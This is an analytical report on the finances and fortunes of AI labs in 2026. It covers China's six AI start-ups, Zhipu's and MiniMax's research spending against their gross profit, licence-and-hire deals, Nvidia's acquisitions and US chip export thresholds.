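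Klepper's model fits AI labs poorly when it comes to investors. Its carmakers choose the research budget that maximises the current year's profit, so none of them would spend over ten times its gross profit on research, as Zhipu did in 2025. Labs do this because shareholders are paying for profits that may come much later. Investors' confidence can therefore keep a weak lab going for years, and losing it can put even a fairly good lab in trouble within months.

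Leaving is also less final for a lab. A carmaker that stopped making cars dropped out of Klepper's data, while a lab can pivot and keep its customers. It isn't clear that the shakeout has begun, given how many companies entered in 2026. The American car industry started in 1895 and took 14 years to reach its peak number of firms, whereas ChatGPT only came out in late 2022.

### What happened to the six tigers

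Six Chinese start-ups provide a small but useful test of the theory because they started with much the same goal. In 2023, the press compared their model sizes and fundraising speed, and asked which would become China's OpenAI. Three years later, they have quite different businesses.

| Lab | Founded | Peak valuation | Turning point | Business in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 2019 | Over HK$1 trillion ($128 billion), June 2026 | Hong Kong listing, January 8, 2026 | Access to its models, mainly for coding |
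| MiniMax | Around the start of 2022 | About HK$464 billion ($59 billion), March 2026 | Hong Kong listing, January 9, 2026 | Access to its models; companion and video apps |
| Moonshot | 2023 | $35 billion, July 2026 | Growth in paid use, then Kimi K3, 2026 | The Kimi assistant; access to its models |
| StepFun | 2023 | $5–6 billion before new money, 2026 | New chairman, January 2026 | Models for phone makers; its own phone |
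| Baichuan | 2023 | 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), July 2024 | Turn to medicine, April 2025 | Medical models and an AI family doctor |
| 01.AI | 2023 | Over $1 billion, 2023 | End of its largest pretraining, late 2024 | AI agents for businesses |

The valuations are only roughly comparable. A stock market price reflects many trades, while a private valuation may come from a few investors buying a small stake. Even the market figures vary between reports. Another column, TMTPost's *无人再议AI六小龙*, puts MiniMax's peak at HK$410 billion.

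Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI gave up first. According to TMTPost, it disbanded its pretraining team at the end of 2024 and the core members moved to Alibaba, which TMTPost takes to mean that 01.AI had abandoned its own base models. Huxiu's *阶跃星辰* (2026), mainly a profile of StepFun, describes a narrower retreat: 01.AI stopped training models of over a trillion parameters and started helping businesses install DeepSeek's. In both accounts, 01.AI no longer competes to build the largest models.

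The pivot worked, at least for the company and its shareholders. TMTPost puts 01.AI's yearly running costs at a little over 200 million yuan and its audited 2025 revenue at 250 million. If both figures are right, the company was roughly breaking even while Zhipu was losing billions. 01.AI now plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027.

Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, raised 5 billion yuan in July 2024. Nine months later he told staff that the company would give up general models and concentrate on medicine. Nearly all of his co-founders objected, and over the following year or so the last of them left. Baichuan still trains models. *AI六小虎的分水岭* (凌霄, 2026), a column by a technology investor, cites its medical model Baichuan-M4 to argue that labs like this are getting closer to paying customers. That may be right, but hospitals buy slowly, and a medical product also needs clinical data and regulators'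 approval. Wang has said that the company has 3 billion yuan in the bank, so it can afford to wait for a while.

StepFun has kept training general models but has struggled to find a way to sell them. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president, founded it in April 2023, after Microsoft passed over his proposal to build its own large models. StepFun launched a general assistant and a role-playing chatbot, and spent several million yuan a month advertising each. It planned to create a "data flywheel", in which users' conversations would improve the model and the better model would attract more users. Huxiu reports that conversations with the role-playing bot were of limited use in improving the model's general abilities. Each message also cost money to answer. StepFun closed the bot in September 2025, and its assistant had only about 506,000 monthly users by June 2026.

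StepFun did much better as a supplier. By early 2026, its models were running on more than 42 million phones from brands such as OPPO and Honor. But the phone makers controlled what the models could do, and most owners had probably never heard of StepFun. Yin Qi, a co-founder of the facial recognition company Megvii, became chairman in January 2026 and took charge of fundraising and devices. The company raised over 5 billion yuan in one round and nearly $2.5 billion in the next. In October, it released its own phone for 3,999 yuan, or about $600. It now has to pay for hardware development, sales and repairs on top of training, so the phone seems unlikely to relieve the pressure of high fixed costs.

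StepFun also lost people because of its changes of direction. The head of its video model work left in June 2025 with some of his core team, and the partner in charge of consumer products left around the same time to found a company. Many early employees had accepted lower salaries in return for share options. StepFun has since notified at least 30 former employees that it would buy back their options. Some rejected the price and went to court, where the case is still open.

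Moonshot might have gone the same way. It spent heavily on promoting Kimi in 2024, cut its advertising after DeepSeek's free app took off in early 2025, and for some time attracted much less attention. Its valuation then rose from $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion by July 2026, when Moonshot was seeking more money at $50 billion. Part of the recovery came before Kimi K3. TMTPost reports that Moonshot's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) tripled from $100 million in March to $300 million in mid-June. But investors were still hesitant in June, when intermediaries selling a share of the funding round reportedly spent days without finding a buyer. After K3 came out, shares were reportedly in high demand.

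Within 48 hours of K3's release, requests had nearly reached the limit of what Moonshot's chips could handle, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. According to TMTPost, a heavy user who has two long conversations a day with Kimi can also cost Moonshot more in computing than the subscription brings in. On September 2, Moonshot filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong.

Zhipu and MiniMax had gone public eight months earlier. Zhipu, which had been on the US Entity List for a year by then, rose 13% on its first day. MiniMax listed the next day and rose 109%. The listings gave both companies access to far more investors, who have been generous but nervous. By September 11, MiniMax was worth 78% less than at its March peak. Zhipu had lost over 60% of its peak value, though its shares still traded at about seven times the offer price.

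### Were there only three places?

In March 2025, Kai-Fu Lee predicted that only three companies in China would end up developing large base models: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. He had an interest in saying so, since his company, 01.AI, had just stopped competing to build such models and was basing its business on DeepSeek's.

All three companies Lee expected to survive are still in the race, but so far he has been wrong about how many others would last. Four of the six tigers still train general models, and two of those four have gone public on the strength of that work. The other two, Baichuan and Lee's own company, have stopped training general models. Moonshot, which wasn't on his list, produced the most capable Chinese model of July 2026, and Meituan and Xiaomi have entered the race since he spoke.

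Lee may have been right about the costs but underestimated how long investors would pay them. Even DeepSeek, whose founder Liang Wenfeng had said that money was never the problem, took outside money for the first time in June 2026. It raised over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang, according to TMTPost. Twenty-one months is also a short time for an industry to shrink to three firms. Carmakers took decades, so Lee's forecast could still come true if the money runs out before the labs can support themselves.

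### When could Zhipu's sales pay for its research?

Zhipu and MiniMax are among the few start-ups training large models that publish audited accounts. In 2025, Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development, 4.4 times its revenue of 724 million yuan (about $100 million). MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of $79 million, and Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO* puts the company's research spending at $253 million, 3.2 times as much.

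The more important comparison is with gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of supplying the service, because a lab can't pay researchers with money it has already spent on inference. The 2026 figures come from Z.AI's interim results and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

| Lab and period | Revenue | Gross profit | Research spending | Research as a multiple of revenue | Research as a multiple of gross profit |
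|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2025 | 724m yuan | 297m yuan | 3,180m yuan | 4.4 | 10.7 |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 954m yuan | 252m yuan | 2,131m yuan | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79m | $20m | $253m | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $117m | $21m | $297m | 2.5 | 14.3 |

MiniMax's research spending has grown relative to its gross profit since 2025, even though the company seems to be improving when measured by revenue. It is selling more access to its models, which has thinner margins than app subscriptions, and it spent more on research in six months than in the whole previous year.

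The headline losses are less informative because they include accounting charges. MiniMax lost $1.87 billion in 2025, but most of that was a charge for the increased value of its preferred shares. Without such items, it lost about $250 million. Zhipu's loss likewise falls from 4.72 billion yuan to 3.18 billion. The Chinese press often complains that Zhipu burns 6.5 yuan for every yuan it earns, but that ratio uses the larger figure and so overstates how much cash the company consumed.

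Zhipu's figures allow a simple estimate of when its gross profit could cover its research. The gap to close is a factor of 10.7. Revenue grew 131.9% in 2025, which means that it multiplied by 2.319, and gross profit would grow at the same rate if the gross margin stayed at 41%. Suppose that research spending grows 50% a year, a little faster than the 45% of 2025. Then:

years to break even = ln(10.72) ÷ ln(2.319 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 5.45

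So gross profit would catch up in about five and a half years. If research spending doubled each year instead, the divisor would be ln(2.319 ÷ 2), and catching up would take about 16 years.

Constant growth is a very optimistic assumption. In the shorter case, Zhipu's revenue would reach about 71 billion yuan, or $10.5 billion, a year, which is less than Anthropic earned in a single quarter. In the longer case, revenue would pass 500 trillion yuan, or about $75 trillion, which is three-quarters of the $100 trillion that Korinek and Vipra give for the whole world economy. In practice, a lab that has to double its research budget every year will not break even at Zhipu's 2025 growth rate, so it needs to grow faster or limit its research spending.

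Zhipu's gross margin may not hold either. It fell from 56% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, so gross profit grew by only 69% that year, about half as fast as revenue. With that growth rate and the actual rise in research spending, the same calculation gives nearly 16 years.

Zhipu's results for the first half of 2026 look much better. Its margin fell again, to 26%, as it moved from installing models on customers' own machines to selling access online. But revenue was five times that of a year earlier, and gross profit grew 164% while research spending grew only 34%. At those rates, gross profit would catch up with research spending in about three years. By the end of August, annualised revenue had reached $1.6 billion, according to TMTPost. At a 26% margin, that would yield about $420 million in gross profit a year, compared with about $630 million in research spending at the first-half rate. Zhipu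 could be much closer to covering its costs than it appeared in its 2025 accounts, provided that customers stay when another lab releases something better and that Zhipu doesn't have to raise research spending sharply to keep them.

It still has to get there. Even in the five-and-a-half-year case, the yearly shortfall keeps growing for most of the period.

| Year | Gross profit (billion yuan) | Research spending (billion yuan) | Shortfall (billion yuan) |
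|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 0.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 2026 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 2027 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 2028 | 3.7 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| 2029 | 8.6 | 16.1 | 7.5 |
| 2030 | 19.9 | 24.2 | 4.3 |
| 2031 | 46.1 | 36.2 | None |

From 2026 to 2030, the shortfalls add up to 28.5 billion yuan, before any spending on sales or administration. Zhipu's listing raised 4.5 billion yuan. At the end of 2025, a week before its shares started trading, Zhipu had 2.3 billion yuan in cash, enough to cover less than nine months of losses at that year's adjusted rate. It also had 5.2 billion yuan in unused bank credit.

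## What happens when a lab cannot raise enough money alone?

When Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, it had enough cash to cover less than nine months of losses, and the listing raised the money it needed. A lab that can't list has to borrow, rely on a larger company or sell itself. It may also have to decide quickly, because each of the usual sources of money can disappear within weeks.

### How labs pay for training

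Most labs start with venture rounds, in which investors buy newly issued shares. The lab never has to repay the money, but it usually needs another round within a year or two. If nobody will pay the previous share price, the lab has to accept a lower one (a "down round"). Employees' share options then lose value while competitors are trying to hire them, so a lab that is already short of money can also lose its staff.

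Some investors also sell computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for part of a stake with cloud credits, which a lab can spend only in the investor's data centres. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The labs had to spend much of the money with their investors, and the FTC staff warned that this could make it harder for the labs to switch suppliers.

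Credits run out, and an investor with its own models may not want to renew them. In *AI独角兽上市潮如何改变AI产业*, a column for the Chinese business news site Yicai, 滕 and 何 (2026) point out that Microsoft, Google and Amazon now compete with the labs they funded. They also describe "circular" deals, in which a chip maker invests in a lab and the lab uses the money to buy its chips. The same dollars can then support several companies' revenues and valuations. If a buyer as large as OpenAI couldn't honour its contracts, the chip makers would lose sales and presumably have less to invest in other labs.

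S&P Global estimates OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at more than $1 trillion over ten years and compares this with annual revenue of $20 billion, "a mere 2%". This understates how much revenue could cover, because it compares one year's revenue with ten years' spending. Spread evenly, the commitments come to about $100 billion a year, but revenue would still cover only about a fifth of that. 滕 and 何 cite reports that OpenAI's finance chief had warned colleagues that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly.

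Lenders also accept AI chips as security. According to 滕 and 何, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone provided a $35 billion chip loan for Anthropic. Such a loan lets a lab raise money without selling more shares, but chips lose value quickly. For example, a lab might borrow $700 million against chips worth $1 billion, and a new generation of chips might then cut their resale value to $600 million. Even if the lab sold every chip, it could not repay the whole loan from the sale, and it would have no chips left to run its models. S&P Global adds that many such obligations don't appear as ordinary debt in a company's accounts, so outsiders may not notice the risk.

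Smaller companies are borrowing more too. PitchBook, a firm that collects data on private companies, found that the average late-stage venture loan in the United States reached $68.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest in nearly ten years. The median was only $10.8 million, so a few very large loans pulled up the average. 滕 and 何 think some middling companies borrow because selling shares would reveal that their valuation had fallen. Debt can hide this for a while, but the interest makes their cash run out sooner.

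A public listing gives a lab access to the most money, provided that market conditions are good. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially to list in June 2026. OpenAI then put off its listing until 2027, while Anthropic was still amending its prospectus in November. Both can afford to wait, unlike a lab with six months of cash. In China, Shanghai's STAR Market gave AI model developers a new way to list in June by extending to them rules written for biotech companies that had not yet made a profit.

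### Where did the money go in 2026?

Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI together took 67.3% of the world's private investment in AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to 滕 and 何, who don't name the source of their data. American venture investment was also concentrated that quarter. Five deals accounted for 73% of the $267 billion invested, according to the *Venture Monitor*, a report cited by Huxiu that PitchBook publishes with the National Venture Capital Association. The money went to the same three labs, plus the self-driving car company Waymo and the data company Databricks. OpenAI's $122 billion round alone was nearly half of the $267 billion.

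PitchBook also reported a widely quoted 37.5% fall in the value of American private equity deals in the second quarter. Private equity mostly means funds buying established companies, often with borrowed money, so the figure is a poor measure of funding for AI labs. Anthropic raised $65 billion that same quarter.

| Figure for 2026 | What it measures | Original provider |
|---|---|---|
| 67.3% | Share of global private AI investment that went to Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, first quarter | Not named |
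| 73% | Share of US venture investment that went into five deals, first quarter | PitchBook and NVCA |
| −37.5% | Change in US private equity deal value, first to second quarter | PitchBook |
| $515.8 billion | US venture investment, first three quarters | PitchBook and NVCA |
| $679 billion | Global start-up funding, first three quarters | Crunchbase |
| $170.9 billion | Global venture investment, third quarter | KPMG |

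If American companies raised $267 billion in venture capital in the first quarter and $515.8 billion in the first three, they raised about $249 billion in the second and third quarters combined. That averages $124 billion per quarter, less than half of the first quarter's total. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few very large rounds. The first quarter's total is about $72 billion without its five largest deals, and the next two quarters average $92 billion without Anthropic's $65 billion. This comparison slightly favors the later quarters because it excludes only one of their deals, but there is no sign that funding for other companies collapsed.

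Venture funding went to fewer companies. *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026) reported that the number of venture deals worldwide fell by 23% even as their total value set a record. Its global total is slightly higher than Crunchbase's because the data firms count differently. In the third quarter, 27 rounds of at least $1 billion made up about a third of all start-up funding, according to Crunchbase data in Huxiu. The KPMG report covered in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) describes the same concentration. AI received almost two-thirds of global venture funding by Crunchbase's count, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

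By the end of the year, money was plentiful but hard to get without a famous founder, a top model or a large customer base. The US central bank had just raised interest rates for the first time in 14 months, and the government was paying over 5% to borrow for ten years. Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop still raised $1.2 billion in December. Mid-tier labs had a harder time. S&P Global had predicted in February that companies which raised money during the excitement of 2024 would face a "sorting process". 滕 and 何 see three options for them: selling to a much larger company, specialising in one industry, or borrowing until investors' mood improves.

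### Stability AI had users but not enough customers

Stability AI, in London, went through this early. It released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with open weights in August 2022, and the model became very popular. Two months later the company raised $101 million at a reported valuation of $1 billion.

Open weights helped Stable Diffusion spread, but they also made it hard to charge for. Anyone with a decent graphics card could run it at home, and other companies could build products on it without paying Stability AI. Meanwhile, the company rented thousands of chips to train new models. Forbes reported in March 2024 that it had been on course to spend $99 million on computing in 2023 and $54 million on wages and other running costs, against revenue of $11 million. That gap of $142 million is more than the company raised in its 2022 round, so another round of that size would have covered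 less than a year of losses.

The founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive that month. Several researchers behind Stable Diffusion also left, and some started a competing lab, Black Forest Labs. By then Stability AI reportedly owed close to $100 million to cloud providers and other creditors.

In June 2024 a group of investors that included Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, rescued Stability AI with a reported $80 million. That would not have been enough without help from suppliers, who reportedly forgave about $100 million in debt and released the company from another $300 million in future commitments. They would probably have recovered very little if the company had gone bankrupt, because its main product was free to download.

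The new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, had run the visual effects company Weta FX. He turned Stability AI towards tools for film, advertising, music and games, where customers pay for software that fits into their work, and announced in December 2024 that the company had no debt left. Stability AI recovered as a smaller, more specialised business, without most of the people who had made it famous, and it no longer looks like a contender to build the leading general models.

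### How a licence-and-hire deal works

A lab that still has its team can get a better price through a licence-and-hire deal like Inflection's, which usually happens in four steps:

1. The large company offers jobs to the founders and the researchers it wants. They resign from the lab, often in return for shares in their new employer that they receive over several years.
2. It pays the lab for a licence to use its models, code or other technology. The licence is normally non-exclusive, so the lab still owns everything and can license it to others.
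3. The lab passes most of the fee on to its investors, and sometimes to employees who hold shares.
4. The lab carries on with its name, its contracts, the remaining staff and whatever cash is left, usually under a new chief executive.

Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, with about $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Nearly all of the team had moved to Microsoft within a week.

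An ordinary purchase is much slower. The buyer must examine the company's debts and legal disputes, because it will inherit them, and the shareholders must approve the sale. In the United States, the parties must also notify the government of large purchases of shares or assets (over $119.5 million in 2024) and then wait, usually 30 days, or many months if officials ask for more information. Hiring people does not trigger this rule, and a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't either.

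Adept and Character.AI made similar deals within five months of Inflection's. The payments in the table are press estimates, since none of the buyers published a price.

| | Inflection AI | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Pi, a companionable chatbot | Agents that operate office software | Chatbots that play characters |
| Money raised before the deal | $1.5 billion | About $415 million | About $190 million |
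| Large company and date | Microsoft, March 2024 | Amazon, June 2024 | Google, August 2024 |
| Reported payment | About $650 million | About $330 million | About $2.7 billion |
| Who left | Two of three founders and nearly all staff | The chief executive, other co-founders and about two-thirds of staff | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff |
| Reported result for investors | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money | Roughly their money back | About 2.5 times the last valuation |
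| What the lab did next | Custom models for businesses; kept Pi | Agents for businesses | Kept its chatbots, using other labs' open models |

A $650 million payment alone can't have given Inflection's investors a profit on $1.5 billion, so the reported return presumably includes unspent cash and the shares they kept. A similar caveat applies to Adept's numbers.

Character.AI was in a much stronger position than the other two. It had about 20 million monthly users, and its co-founder Noam Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, while working at Google. Google probably paid much of the $2.7 billion to get him back. But Character.AI also earned little compared with the cost of training, and a few weeks after the deal its interim chief executive said that competing to build large models had become too expensive. Adept similarly said that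 its original plan would have meant spending much of its time raising money for models instead of building its product.

A licence does not protect the larger company from everything. When parents sued Character.AI over harm to their children, they sued Google as well.

### Is hiring a team the same as buying a company?

Taking on a lab's staff and know-how without buying the company can count as a merger in Britain, as the CMA's decision on Inflection showed. Germany's competition authority agreed in November 2024 that such a deal was a merger, but it couldn't review Inflection's because the company had done too little business in Germany. Future buyers therefore know that both authorities will look at the people and know-how that change hands, whatever the contract is called.

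American law is less clear on this. The main merger statute, the Clayton Act, covers purchases of shares or "assets", and a court would have to decide whether a team plus a non-exclusive licence is an asset. The FTC reportedly looked into Microsoft's and Amazon's deals in 2024, and the Justice Department reportedly looked into Google's in 2025. None of these inquiries is known to have led to a challenge in court, and none of the hires returned to their former companies.

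A larger deal has now revived the question. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs chips for inference, and hired its top executives. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had set up the deal this way to avoid a merger review. The purpose matters because US rules disregard any arrangement made to avoid notifying the government. If officials could prove that this was Nvidia's purpose, the company couldn't defend itself simply by showing that it had bought no shares.

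鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* reports that department officials are also asking whether Nvidia promised customers more of its scarce AI chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The article cautions that an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

### Losing founders with billions in the bank

Some labs lose their leaders even though they have plenty of money. This is worse for investors than a licence-and-hire deal, because a competitor that hires the leaders away by offering them better jobs pays the lab nothing.

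Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing until they had built it. Investors valued SSI at $30 billion in March 2025, when it had about 20 employees and no revenue. Meta tried to buy the company that year and Sutskever refused, so Meta hired Gross, SSI's chief executive, and Sutskever took over his job.

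SSI survived this rather easily. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in the lab, which expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Huxiu puts SSI's fundraising in that quarter at $5 billion. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product was close, but no release seems to have followed yet. Having no product may have helped SSI, since it had no customers to disappoint when Gross left and investors had mainly been betting on Sutskever.

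Thinking Machines Lab has lost more people. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in October 2025. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz, another co-founder, returned to OpenAI with at least one colleague. By November a third of the team had left, according to a report on the Russian business site RB.RU, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026).

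Yet the company released its first general model during all this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, about three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. If a lab is defined as a company that trains new general models, Thinking Machines became one only after several of its founders had left. A lab can evidently survive losing a third of its team if those who stay know how to finish a training run. It is less clear whether the remaining team can make the next model as good.

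Investors don't seem too worried. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with the venture firm Accel likely to lead the round. Estimates of the round's size start at $1 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) put it at $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, and the November report also put it at $5 billion. The round had still not closed at that point. If it closes on those terms, the lab will get up to $3 billion from Nvidia, which it will probably also pay for chips.

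xAI lost every founder except Elon Musk, and by then it was no longer on its own.

### Why did xAI join SpaceX?

xAI was hardly short of investors. It raised $20 billion in January 2026 and merged with SpaceX a month later. The all-share deal valued SpaceX at a reported $1 trillion, four times as much as xAI, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. Musk controlled both, and he argued that future AI data centres belonged in space, which would obviously suit a rocket company.

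There was also a simpler financial reason. xAI was spending far more than it earned, while SpaceX had a profitable satellite internet business and was preparing to go public. SpaceX listed in June, and its market value passed $2 trillion on the second day. 滕 and 何 report that in the same month it issued $25 billion in debt and agreed to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion in shares. That price was about 23 times Cursor's annualised revenue of about $2.6 billion. An independent xAI could hardly have afforded this, having raised a third of that amount in a funding round a few months earlier.

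SpaceX has also signed a contract to supply cloud computing to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. The contract lets the group earn money from its chips even if xAI's own models sell badly, but it also gives SpaceX another use for the hardware if xAI falls behind. xAI now has to be a better use of SpaceX's money than rockets, satellites or renting out the chips, whereas an independent lab has to keep its investors' confidence.

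### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a model-sharing site that many labs rely on to distribute open weights. It trains some small models but is not a frontier lab. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced on September 3 that Nvidia would buy it for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said it has more than 3 million models and 18 million users.

The sale was not a rescue, since Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, at a valuation of $7 billion. According to Huang, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later approached Nvidia himself as he considered the company's future. Hugging Face sold for 86 times its 2025 revenue of about $150 million. Few owners would refuse that price, and it is hard to see how the company could soon have justified it alone.

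Huang promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. The Justice Department is nonetheless asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to the Reuters report that Stan describes. A platform owner can favour its own products without excluding others, for example by making models run more smoothly on its chips or ranking them higher in search results. Huang's promises rule out requiring Nvidia's hardware, but they do less to rule out this kind of favouritism.

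Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, at least four months after the announcement.

### Do these deals weaken competition?

Critics complain that each deal leaves one fewer independent lab and makes a dominant company stronger. The 2024 deals partly support this. Character.AI stopped trying to build large models, Adept concentrated on agents and Inflection gave up competing at the frontier. Their best researchers went to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which already had the most computing power and held large stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic.

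Defenders of these deals reply that the labs were running out of options anyway. A deal returns money to investors, who can put it into new companies, and lets researchers continue their work with far more chips. Investors might also be less willing to back a risky lab if regulators took away the most likely way of getting their money back.

The argument that returned capital can fund new labs is reasonable for small ones. The three payments total about $3.7 billion, enough for three seed rounds like Discovery Loop's. But that is only 3% of what OpenAI raised in a single round, so returned capital will not create many new competitors at the frontier.

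The claim that these deals keep researchers at work is weaker, because people with such rare skills would have found work anyway. When Stability AI ran into trouble, no large company took over its team, and some of its best researchers started Black Forest Labs. That was bad for Stability AI's investors but good for competition, because there would have been one fewer lab if Microsoft had hired all those researchers in 2024.

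The most important factor in judging such a deal is how strong the lab would have been without it. Inflection had so few users that the CMA was probably right to allow its deal. Character.AI is harder to judge because it had the users and the researchers but would have needed a lot of money to keep training models.

The Groq deal is the hardest to defend on these grounds. Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion only three months before Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion, so it was in no danger of closing, and it competed directly with Nvidia in inference chips. Customers did benefit from the deal, since Nvidia had a Groq-branded system in full production by August 2026, but they now have to buy it from Nvidia.

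The next case may be Reflection AI, an American developer of open models. Nvidia already backs the company, and Stan reports that the two are discussing a larger investment or a takeover. If Nvidia completed both that takeover and the Hugging Face purchase, it would own a maker of open models, the main site that distributes them and the leading brand of chips they run on.

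## What do chip shortages and export controls do to a lab?

A lab that has raised enough money may still be unable to buy chips, because they have sold out or because selling them to that lab would be illegal. A shortage mostly means higher prices and longer waits for buyers everywhere. Export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods go abroad, affect labs only in some countries, and a lab can't lawfully get round them by paying more. Chinese labs have had to cope with both since October 2022.

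### Why chips are scarce even without controls

Demand for computing has grown faster than chips have improved. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) analysed 102 Nvidia chips in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* and found that speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, or grew about 1.6 times a year. They cite estimates that the computing large models need doubles every six to ten months, or grows 2.3 to four times a year. Labs therefore need between 1.4 and 2.5 times as many chips every year to keep up with the trend. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

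Memory has improved even more slowly. An AI chip sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's weights and feed them to the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and speed of chips' memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A newer processor can therefore spend more of its time waiting for data, and a lab with a very large model may have to buy extra chips to get enough memory.

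Power use per chip has risen slowly, doubling about every 15 years, but a lab with twice as many chips still needs nearly twice as much electricity. At full load, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

The largest companies reserve chips and power long in advance, so a small lab has to wait or rent from one of them. Shortages can hold back even a lab that is otherwise doing well. In 2026, for example, they left Moonshot and Zhipu unable to meet demand for their models, though both labs are Chinese, so export controls had probably made their shortages worse.

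### How the US measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and some of the machines for making them. The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Under this October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it met two conditions at once: it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance. Officials later named the measure total processing performance (TPP):

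TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

Each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the first two terms multiplied together give the chip's ordinary speed rating. The H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, but the score stays almost the same because each number is half as long. If a chip's scores differ, the highest one counts.

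The export controls covered only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could comply by reducing just one. It kept the H100's arithmetic speed, slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explain that officials dropped the link-speed condition because they thought chips like the H800 were nearly as good for training. Since then, a data-centre chip has needed a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The lower threshold is meant to stop labs from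 buying more, smaller chips with the same total power, a workaround that the law firm Baker McKenzie also describes. Chips slightly below these limits need a quicker, lighter form of approval, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20. It does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. The H20 was therefore just below the thresholds for even the lighter approval, almost certainly by design.

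| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| First needed a licence for China | October 2022 | October 2023 | April 2025 | From launch |

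### Why the H20 was poor at training but good at inference

The H20 can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but it has more and faster memory. This matters because training and inference place different demands on a chip.

In training, a model processes huge batches of text at once. The chip uses each weight it reads from memory in many calculations before it needs the next one, so arithmetic usually limits the speed of training. DeepSeek's V3 run took 57 days on 2,048 H800s. If arithmetic were the only limit, the same number of H20s would have needed about 380 days. A lab could use 6.7 times as many H20s to finish in the same time, but it would have to buy them, power them and keep them all working together.

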